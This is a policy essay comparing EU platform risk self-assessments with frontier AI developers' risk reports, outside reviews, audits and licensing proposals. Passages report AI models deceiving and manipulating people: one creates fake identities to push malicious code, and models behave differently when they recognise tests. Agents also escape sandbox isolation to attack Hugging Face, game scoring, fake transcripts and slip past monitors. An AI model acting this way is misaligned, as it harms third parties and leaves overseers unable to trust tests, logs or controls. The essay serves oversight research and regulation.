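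| The risk of catastrophe is therefore very low | Reasoning about full automation | The reasoning itself |

METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report with access to additional non-public material, and thought the survey provided little evidence because few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that a reader who saw only the summary could not have found. In a survey of 20 people, for example, one answer is 5 per cent of the total.

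METR didn't need special access to object to the last step. It argued that Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but that AI could speed up research substantially and dangerously well before then.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged later. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one of those fields. The lack of such reports is useful evidence only because Anthropic had released the model, since outside users cannot report what an unreleased model does.

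METR notes in its updated review that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of it through other work with Anthropic, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

Anthropic responded to criticism. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version of this report, and wrote a second review that anticipated the changes. Anthropic had also revised an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and received a new one on 3 March. X, by comparison, declined to act on its first auditor's main criticisms of its risk assessment and then changed auditors.

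### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that Anthropic's safeguards would probably stop any misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about. Critics can therefore challenge a particular premise, which is harder with a single score like those in X's assessment. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is not an independent reviewer.

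Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its safeguards, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

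Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably lower than it would have been with the same number of public conversations. But the gap was already nine months old when Anthropic issued its February report. The company had missed it, even though a switched-off filter is one of the simplest problems an inspector could check for.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing mistakes it did not have to disclose. He found the report moderately reassuring overall, provided that the company had not left out the worst mistakes, a condition readers cannot check.

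METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. Its review of the misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light because it relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Under the DSA, however, a platform has no right to suppress its auditor's report.

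### How fast is Anthropic's research?

METR's other review was part of a much deeper investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

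According to the public version of the August report, AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research into better AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Claude was already writing a large majority of the code the company added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly have exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

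METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was literally true, but it implied that the models were below the threshold when the company's own evidence could not show whether they were.

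TikTok's internal files also contained a more informative number than its risk assessment did, but the public learned it only through a botched redaction. Anthropic, by contrast, invited an outside review by METR and let it publish its criticism.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The team was not unanimous.

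The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026.

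Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. Including newer internal models made a lasting change in that rate seem more likely, but outsiders could not have included them.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR listed the kinds of material it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

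Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's reason is better than most of the platforms' appeals to trade secrets, because helping competitors go faster could increase the risk being assessed. But withholding the information also suits Anthropic commercially, and readers cannot judge whether every redaction was necessary.

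Anthropic also controlled part of the scope. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on the subject.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models. It therefore has less to lose financially than an audit firm with an annual contract, but it depends on developers for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked that member's work. METR also provides technical assistance to the AI Office, which supervises the same companies.

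The estimate mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thought the company had already met it.

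That reading is plausible but not certain. METR compared recent progress with the average for a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, whereas the policy compares it with the fastest earlier rate. A doubling by METR's measure could therefore be less than a doubling by Anthropic's.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing to sell shares to the public that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Three months earlier, the public had read "not yet by a factor of 2". Companies can be liable to investors for misleading statements in such a filing, which may have encouraged Anthropic to be plainer there than in its risk report.

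### Models that recognise tests

Tests of how an AI model behaves are useful only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Suppose a model faces 1,000 tests, recognises 900 of them as tests and behaves well in all of those. In the other 100 it misbehaves five times. The overall misbehaviour rate is 0.5 per cent, but the rate is 5 per cent when the model does not recognise the test. The error affects every later step of the assessment, including the estimate of how much misbehaviour the safeguards must catch. More tests of the same kind won't help, because the model will recognise most of those as well.

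In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to PulseAugur, METR had raised a similar concern about the earlier sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

The UK government's AI Security Institute and Bot Mutiny both report that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) replayed the scenario with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the lower attack rate alone cannot show whether they have become better behaved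 or merely better at spotting tests.

In the replays, the model did not attack less when the institute told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. A mistaken belief that nobody would get hurt therefore does not seem to explain the original attack.

### The OpenAI incident

The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had put about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, so its safeguards depended on keeping the agents apart. But the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

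The public and the EU both learned of the break-in from OpenAI, the EU through either the company's blog post or a notification under the AI Act.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI, without payment. Their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026; reproduced by beSpacific, 2026), covers mainly 7 to 13 July and notes that OpenAI chose that period as the scope of the incident. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

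According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test, but the investigators concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the scoring worked. Hiding the solutions more carefully may not prevent similar incidents, because agents that mainly pursue a high score will look for a way to influence any scoring system.

The investigators also found that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were fake. Developers use transcripts to monitor their agents and reconstruct incidents, so a safety argument that assumes the transcripts are reliable needs separate evidence that the agents cannot alter them.

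In another exercise, METR and Redwood spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used until 21 July to monitor its internal agents, and found several. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its training and moving resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the decision to the break-in and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promised more secure research environments and more monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained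 limited access to the internet.

During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as in those industries would be hard, because each level of capability brings new complexities.

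A safety case for the July test would have had to include evidence for the claim that the agents could not communicate with one another. A reviewer could then have tried to disprove that claim before the test began. That would have been more useful than a rating of the overall risk, but only if the reviewer was free to reject the safety case and delay the test.

By November, OpenAI had turned some of its promises into specific controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides them into three stages: research, use by staff, and release. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI's strongest models continually search the research environment for ways out. Training takes place without a live internet connection, and monitoring software stops a job if a model gets online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI also says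 it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which an inspector with access could check by timing a shutdown.

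## Which lessons from platforms carry over to frontier AI?

Under both EU laws, the company assesses its own risks and the Commission alone supervises it. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, argues that the laws share a single regulatory approach despite their different wording. The AI Act's list of risks looks closed, for example, but it includes harm to "society as a whole", which could cover almost anything. Hacker and colleagues see larger differences, because risks on a platform mostly spread "horizontally" from user to user, while those of an AI model also spread "vertically" into the products that other companies build on it.

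Lessons about how companies behave when they grade themselves should therefore carry over better than lessons about what anyone can measure.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Platforms could largely set the standards for their own risk assessments, and this lesson carries over almost completely to frontier AI. Under X's scoring formula, a risk with well-documented safeguards could never rate above "medium", and auditors mostly accepted their clients' definitions. Frontier AI developers have similar freedom, because the Code of Practice requires signatories to cover four risks but lets them decide how much of each is acceptable.

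Palumbo (2025), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, considers such freedom a constitutional problem. In *Meroni*, a case from the 1950s, the EU's Court of Justice limited the powers that a European authority could hand to private bodies. Under that ruling and later ones, only the legislature may make choices that weigh conflicting public interests. Anyone else given a power must use it according to criteria objective enough for a court to review. Palumbo argues that the DSA breaks this rule by letting companies and the Commission decide what healthy civic discourse is, or when to restrict lawful speech to protect it. The court has never applied the rule to this kind of regulation, and Palumbo accepts that the problem is less evident under the AI Act.

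Frontier AI companies face a different political choice from platforms. Hardly anyone disputes that helping a terrorist make a pathogen is harmful, but companies have to decide how large a chance of it to accept in a model that also helps vaccine researchers. Many of the people who would bear that risk never use the product.

### Checking procedures and checking conclusions

The complaint that reviewers only check procedures does not carry over well from platforms to frontier AI. EY judged YouTube's risk assessment largely by whether the company had followed its own procedures. Outside evaluators of AI tend to start by testing what a model can do, and METR rejected some of the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusions.

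AI developers may need more process review than the criticism of platform audits would suggest, because testing a model doesn't show whether its safeguards are running. For example, no test of a model's knowledge of virology would have revealed that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for contractors. Accounting firms are good at routine checks of this kind.

Drawing on audits in other industries, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends combining standard requirements for evidence with professional judgment, because companies learn to satisfy any fixed checklist. It also warns that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. Designers of AI audits must either state openly that the audits don't cover some kinds of deception or provide for unusually deep access and testing.

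The large accounting firms also declined to give assurance about platforms' algorithms. Evaluators of frontier AI can't exclude the algorithm, because it is what they examine. But they face the same difficulty as the firms, which wanted criteria that would lead different auditors to the same result. Nobody has such criteria for whether people could lose control of a model. If a law required a formal opinion on this, an accounting firm would probably ask the developer to define the standard, as firms ask platforms to do under the DSA.

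### Misuse and ordinary use

In their risk assessments, platforms wrote at length about people who misuse their services, such as propagandists and groomers, but much less about their own design choices, such as endless scrolling. AI developers have done better at examining their own product. Loss of control is a danger from the model itself, and Anthropic considers in its reports whether its models might work against the company.

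The criticism of platforms does apply to harm from everyday use of AI. Hacker and colleagues find a "fundamental rights gap" in the Code, because its four compulsory risks do not include large-scale discrimination or the systematic production of false information. A developer must consider such harms but can conclude that they are not systemic. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, give the example of chatbots that flatter their users, which in some cases has led to delusions and self-harm. This harm comes from ordinary use of the product, as it does when a teenager watches an endless feed of dieting videos on a platform.

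The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) objected to such narrowing while the Code was still in draft. It argued, by analogy with the DSA, that once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its risks are significant by definition and need no further filtering. Torchio and Goodger welcomed the final Code's removal of the two-tier list of risks from earlier drafts. But they think the list might still be too narrow, and want the AI Office to expand it to cover more risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination.

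The DSA may cover some of what the Code leaves out, especially now that ChatGPT is a designated service. A recital of the AI Act presumes that a model built into a very large platform meets the Act's risk duties if the platform has met its DSA duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. *AI Act and DSA* gives misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a risk that the DSA does not fully address. According to Hacker and colleagues, the Commission went further in its Digital Omnibus proposal and left advance investigations of such combined products to its DSA team alone.

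They think this can work only if companies assess the model and the platform together. A biased answer does limited damage in one conversation but much more if a recommender system shows it to millions of people. Microsoft, for instance, would have to assess both how often a chatbot makes mistakes and how the reach of its search engine, Bing, changes their effect.

Separate assessments could easily miss this. CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, observes that the AI Act's duties fall on developers and have little connection to what happens when content spreads. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* points out that it is still unclear whether a company should assess its whole service, one recommender system or its advertising under the DSA. OpenAI could leave a danger out of its DSA assessment because it belongs in a Model Report, and leave it out of the Model Report because it arises from the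 service.

### What outsiders can see

Outside researchers had no working legal route to platforms' internal data until October 2025. The AI Act gives researchers no equivalent right, and the Code requires developers to publish summaries only where necessary to manage risk. Outsiders will therefore see even less of the official paperwork from AI developers than from platforms.

However, outsiders can test released models themselves. Anyone can put the same question to a chatbot a thousand times, whereas someone studying TikTok mostly sees the feeds of accounts they control. METR relied partly on outside use of Opus 4.6 when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the model. Outsiders can't check unreleased models this way, including those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The lesson about missing data therefore carries over fully to unreleased models, but only partly to released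 ones.

### Why AI may be easier to regulate

The Commission has designated 29 services under the DSA, ranging from app stores to pornography sites. The Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to only five to 15 developers at a time. A regulator can get to know that few companies well and ask them all about the same four risks. It can also compare two models' ability to help a novice in a laboratory, provided that both take the same test, whereas it has no equivalent way to compare Wikipedia with AliExpress.

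Temu lost its case partly because a laboratory could test its chargers. Some dangerous abilities of AI models are also easier to test than damage to civic discourse. For example, a tester can ask a model to break into a computer system and see whether it succeeds. The AI Act explicitly gives the Commission the right to examine the model.

That right is of little use without people who can run the tests. Torchio and Goodger urged the AI Office to recruit more technical experts, and noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had 250 employees. They were more optimistic about outside evaluation. The Code exempts models from it if they are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, but Torchio and Goodger thought it might become normal anyway because developers want to present each release as new. This is doubtful, because a company can advertise a model as much better at spreadsheets and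 still tell the AI Office that it is no more dangerous.

### Why AI may be harder to regulate

Customs officers had inspected parcels of the kinds of goods Temu sold, so the Commission could compare the company's estimate with their findings. Nobody has a comparable record for pandemics started with the help of AI. If a developer's practices carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, it would still have about a 95 per cent chance of getting through five years without one (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). Its record would then look just as good as that of a developer whose yearly risk was one in a million.

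Some of these harms are also irreversible. Hacker and colleagues list irreversibility as one of four criteria for systemic risk, along with scale, harm to society beyond the sum of individual injuries, and complex connections that let a failure spread. A marketplace that underestimates a risk can remove the products and improve its next assessment, but a developer cannot retrieve a model once thieves have copied it.

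Capability tests are supposed to make up for the missing record, but they are still immature. Models may detect that they are being tested. METR's team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and could still only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up.

AI developers also have better reasons for secrecy than platforms do, since a published account of how a model evaded its monitors might help an attacker. Regulators must therefore accept some redactions, which makes it harder to spot the ones that only protect the company.

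Finally, a platform's main risks begin when the public starts using a feature, but an AI model can do harm before its release. Torchio and Goodger warn that regulators may discover dangerous new capabilities too late, because developers don't have to share full Model Reports before release. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a report due at release would have come after the harm.

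### Temu's timetable applied to Claude

The European Commission opened proceedings against Temu on 31 October 2024 and fined it nearly 19 months later, on 28 May 2026. This was fairly quick, as the AliExpress case took 28 months. During those 19 months, Anthropic released at least 12 Claude models, or about one every seven weeks.

| Stage of the Temu case | Claude models released during it |
|---|---|
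| From opening to preliminary findings, July 2025 | 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| From preliminary findings to the fine, May 2026 | Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 |
| From the fine to the accepted action plan, October 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (one underlying model), Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |

The release dates from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 come from Sim, a service that tracks AI models, and those for autumn 2026 come from endoflife.date, which tracks software versions. The count of 12 includes some doubtful cases. Opus 4.8 came out on the day of the fine, only selected companies could use Mythos Preview, and Haiku is Anthropic's smallest type of model. Some releases might also have qualified as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model. If only half of the 12 had needed a full new assessment,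 the Commission would still have been six assessments behind.

If the AI Office took as long over a faulty Model Report, it would be judging an old model, possibly one that nobody could still use. Anthropic regularly retires models, according to its *Model deprecations*, and in 2026 it announced that it would soon retire Sonnet 4.5, which it had released in September 2025. An order to withdraw such a model would achieve little.

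An old model might also leave the regulated category while people are still using it. The AI Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues note that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could therefore lose its status just because better models had appeared, even if it was as widely used and as risky as before. They prefer a fairly stable threshold, but the AI Office rejects a fixed level of capability in its guidelines. The Commission could presumably still punish a breach committed while the duty applied.

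A late fine is most useful when the company's method is at fault. A developer that tests badly for biological risks will probably repeat the mistake in every report, so a decision about one model could improve the assessments of later ones. Temu's action plan likewise applies to its future assessments, not the one from 2024.

Late fines are less likely to stop a company from rushing a release. Suppose a developer would gain €1 billion by releasing a model two months early and sees a one-in-four chance of a €600 million fine a year and a half later. The expected fine is €150 million, so releasing early is still profitable. If the release causes irreversible harm, the fine can only discourage the next company from rushing.

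### A record that others can disprove

The DSA made Temu put an estimate of its risks in writing, and product tests then contradicted it. The best argument for self-assessment is that it makes companies state claims that others can later show to be false. Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research similarly gave METR a claim to check. Without such statements, a regulator would first have to find out what the company believed.

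In *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, Eder builds a broader theory from the DSA's assessments. Eder argues that the Commission should run a procedure that lets civil society refine the standards for managing these risks over time, which Eder calls a "virtuous loop". In Eder's view, the Commission should not set substantive standards itself, because guarantees of free expression bind it directly.

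This loop has worked slowly for platforms. The 2025 assessments were not much more informative than the first, and Watolla found that the Board had mainly compiled other people's claims. The loop would probably work even more slowly for AI, because civil society cannot criticise reports it cannot read. Eder's reason for official restraint is also weaker for AI. A limit on how much a model may help with nerve agents would restrict much less legitimate speech than a rule about political disinformation.

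The best argument against self-assessment is that the company sets the terms. Palumbo expects companies to prefer the risk policies that suit them commercially. The Commission also influences these policies through informal talks, so outsiders may be unable to tell who made a particular choice. And since no accepted theory explains how a platform or an AI model endangers something like democracy, the result of an assessment depends heavily on the method the company picks. In a related criticism, Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act makes systemic risk a flexible legal category but leaves it uncertain.

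A company that sets the terms can also make its record harder to disprove. An estimate of how often customers will encounter illegal products can be proved wrong, whereas a statement that the risk of catastrophe is "very low but not negligible" is compatible with almost any evidence short of a catastrophe. Developers who expect scrutiny have a reason to prefer vaguer statements, and the Code allows this by accepting estimates such as "moderate".

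Which of these arguments is stronger depends on the risk. If a developer claims that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, a tester can prove it wrong, regardless of who chose the wording. For loss of control, tests are less reliable, so the company's own definitions matter more. Palumbo would leave some of these choices to legislators, but accepts that laws may adapt slowly and that politicians have biases too. Legislators have no better measurements than the companies do, but they could decide how much uncertainty is tolerable when a company releases a model, which each developer now largely decides for itself.

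## What would make self-assessment more reliable?

Regulators could let companies assess their own risks but change who checks the assessments or what happens when they are wrong. A field experiment has tested ways to make auditors more independent, and bank supervisors have long experience with banks' own risk models. Most proposals for AI are untried.

### Taking the choice of auditor away from the company

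Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that are likely to pollute heavily to send its regulator a yearly environmental audit. As under the DSA, each factory chose and paid its auditor. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, compared with ten under the DSA, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

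Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the plants at random and made four changes to their audits:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
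- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a pollution reading was within the legal limit. For particulate matter, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit when the true share was 59 per cent. The new system cut the share of false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from bringing in honest firms.

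Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants discharged cleaner water. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity for exceeding the limit slightly, so plants just over it had little reason to clean up, even when auditors reported their pollution accurately.

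The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. Because they introduced the changes as a package, they could not tell which one had the largest effect. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the re-checks might have colluded with the auditors. Gujarat's regulator was also unusually willing. It approved the changes and was part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

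The Commission could do something similar by keeping a list of qualified audit firms, assigning one to each platform and paying it from a fee on all of them. X could not then have replaced the auditor that criticised it. But an auditor may need months to learn how a large platform works, so assigning a new firm every year would waste much of the money. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex clients. The market is also much smaller than in the experiment, where 42 audit firms worked for plants in the sample in the first year. Three firms did nearly all the first DSA audits.

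The re-checks are the hardest part to copy, because nobody can re-measure a platform's effect on elections the way an engineer can take a second sample from the same drain ten days later. Re-checks would suit duties with countable results, such as telling users promptly what happened to their reports, and tests of AI capabilities, which a second evaluator can rerun.

### Asking every company to rate the same case

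Since the mid-2000s, international rules have let big banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. A bank that estimates less risk can hold less capital against losses, which raises its returns, so banks have a reason to underestimate risk.

In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets those rules, published a comparison in which 32 large banks estimated the risk of lending to the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For a bank with capital equal to 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, these differences could move that ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though most banks were within one point.

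The committee's 2017 reforms kept internal models but limited them. Banks may no longer use their own models for operational risk, such as fraud and failed computer systems. They also may no longer use the most flexible kind of model for loans to other banks and large companies. Total risk-weighted assets must now be at least 72.5% of the figure from the standard formula. If the formula gives a bank €100 billion and its own models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

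The committee was strictest where losses are too rare or irregular for a bank to model well. AI catastrophes are rarer still, so the banking precedent is a reason to give little weight to a developer's own estimate of their probability.

A regulator could repeat the comparison with little effort. The Commission could describe an imaginary video app with a million teenage users, endless scrolling and an age check that accepts whatever age users enter, then ask TikTok, X and YouTube to rate the risk to minors. If X rated the risk low and YouTube rated it high, the difference would have to come from their methods. The companies would know they were being tested and might be harsher on the imaginary app than on their own, so the Commission would also have to compare their answers with their assessments of their own platforms.

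The banks' floor would be harder to copy, because there is no standard formula for harm to children or for loss of control of an AI model. A regulator could still impose cruder limits, such as a rule that an age gate of this kind is never an adequate safeguard by itself. The main objection to such limits, which banks also raised against their floor, is that a company with low risk gets less credit for proving it.

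### Common measures and legal limits

Before the first DSA audits, *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) warned that the lack of guidelines could lead to "audit-washing", where platforms use audits to legitimise what they already do. It proposed breaking each broad risk into scenarios specific enough to test. A scenario names a person, a harm and the part of the platform involved, such as a young adult in a crisis whose timeline keeps showing posts about self-harm. The auditor measures how often this happens and can repeat the measurement the next year or on another platform. Under this method, X could not have given a single score to seven different hazards to children.

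*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) offers a decision tree for fundamental rights. The assessor starts with one part of a platform, identifies the people it affects and the right at stake, and then decides whether the interference with that right is justified. The tree also requires an explicit threshold for each category of risk. The researchers developed it in workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts and tried it on scenarios about two imaginary users. This is some evidence that experts can use the tree, but it doesn't show that two companies would reach the same rating.

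Any common measure gives companies a reason to improve the number instead of the product. If the Commission judged apps by average session length, an app could end each session after 20 minutes and immediately start another. Regulators can change the measures from time to time, but that makes the results harder to compare.

A measure of risk also needs a threshold for how much is too much, which legislators could set. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to mitigate a model's catastrophic risk enough that its expected benefits outweigh that risk. Developers would no longer set the threshold themselves, but they could still argue over whether they had met it. A company that expects its model to cure several cancers, for example, could justify a considerable chance of disaster. A numerical limit would be firmer, but nobody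 can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to enforce one. Legislators would probably do better to base requirements on things a tester can observe. For example, they could require particular safeguards once a model passes a given test of its biological knowledge.

### How deep an AI audit should go

All DSA auditors must give reasonable assurance, but some have tested much more than others. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes four levels of assurance for AI companies, so that readers know what an auditor could have missed.

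| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What it could still miss | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through the company's programming interface, some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months; internal documents, staff interviews, reruns of some company tests | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | By mid-2026, with investment |
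| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, in the near term, for the most advanced companies. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even the highest would be small for a company with billions in revenue. Finding enough qualified auditors is a bigger problem. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that might do these audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the proposal.

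METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were long enough for a second-level audit and included the interviews one requires, but METR did not try the unreleased models. A full second-level audit might have discovered that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors, because the auditors compare written policies with practice, but only if their sample had included contractors' conversations.

Several of the paper's other recommendations address faults in the DSA audits. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, auditors should draw a negative inference, so X's redactions and claims of privilege could have counted against it. Conclusions should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, for instance after the developer changes a model. A non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, should inspect the auditors and be able to withdraw their accreditation. It could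 ask why eight DSA auditors tested the same duty on commercial posts in such different ways.

### Licensing the evaluators

Two American proposals differ on who may do this work. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license evaluators. A developer would have to hire one if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The evaluator would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, which is substantive review. Developers above a lower threshold would also need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework, which is process review.

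To get a licence, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its benchmarks and methods for approval, whereas under the DSA the audited company supplies the benchmarks. The government must revoke the licence if models that the evaluator verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the fault and the developer failed to fix it. This would give evaluators a strong reason to report faults, though they might also report every trivial one to protect their licences.

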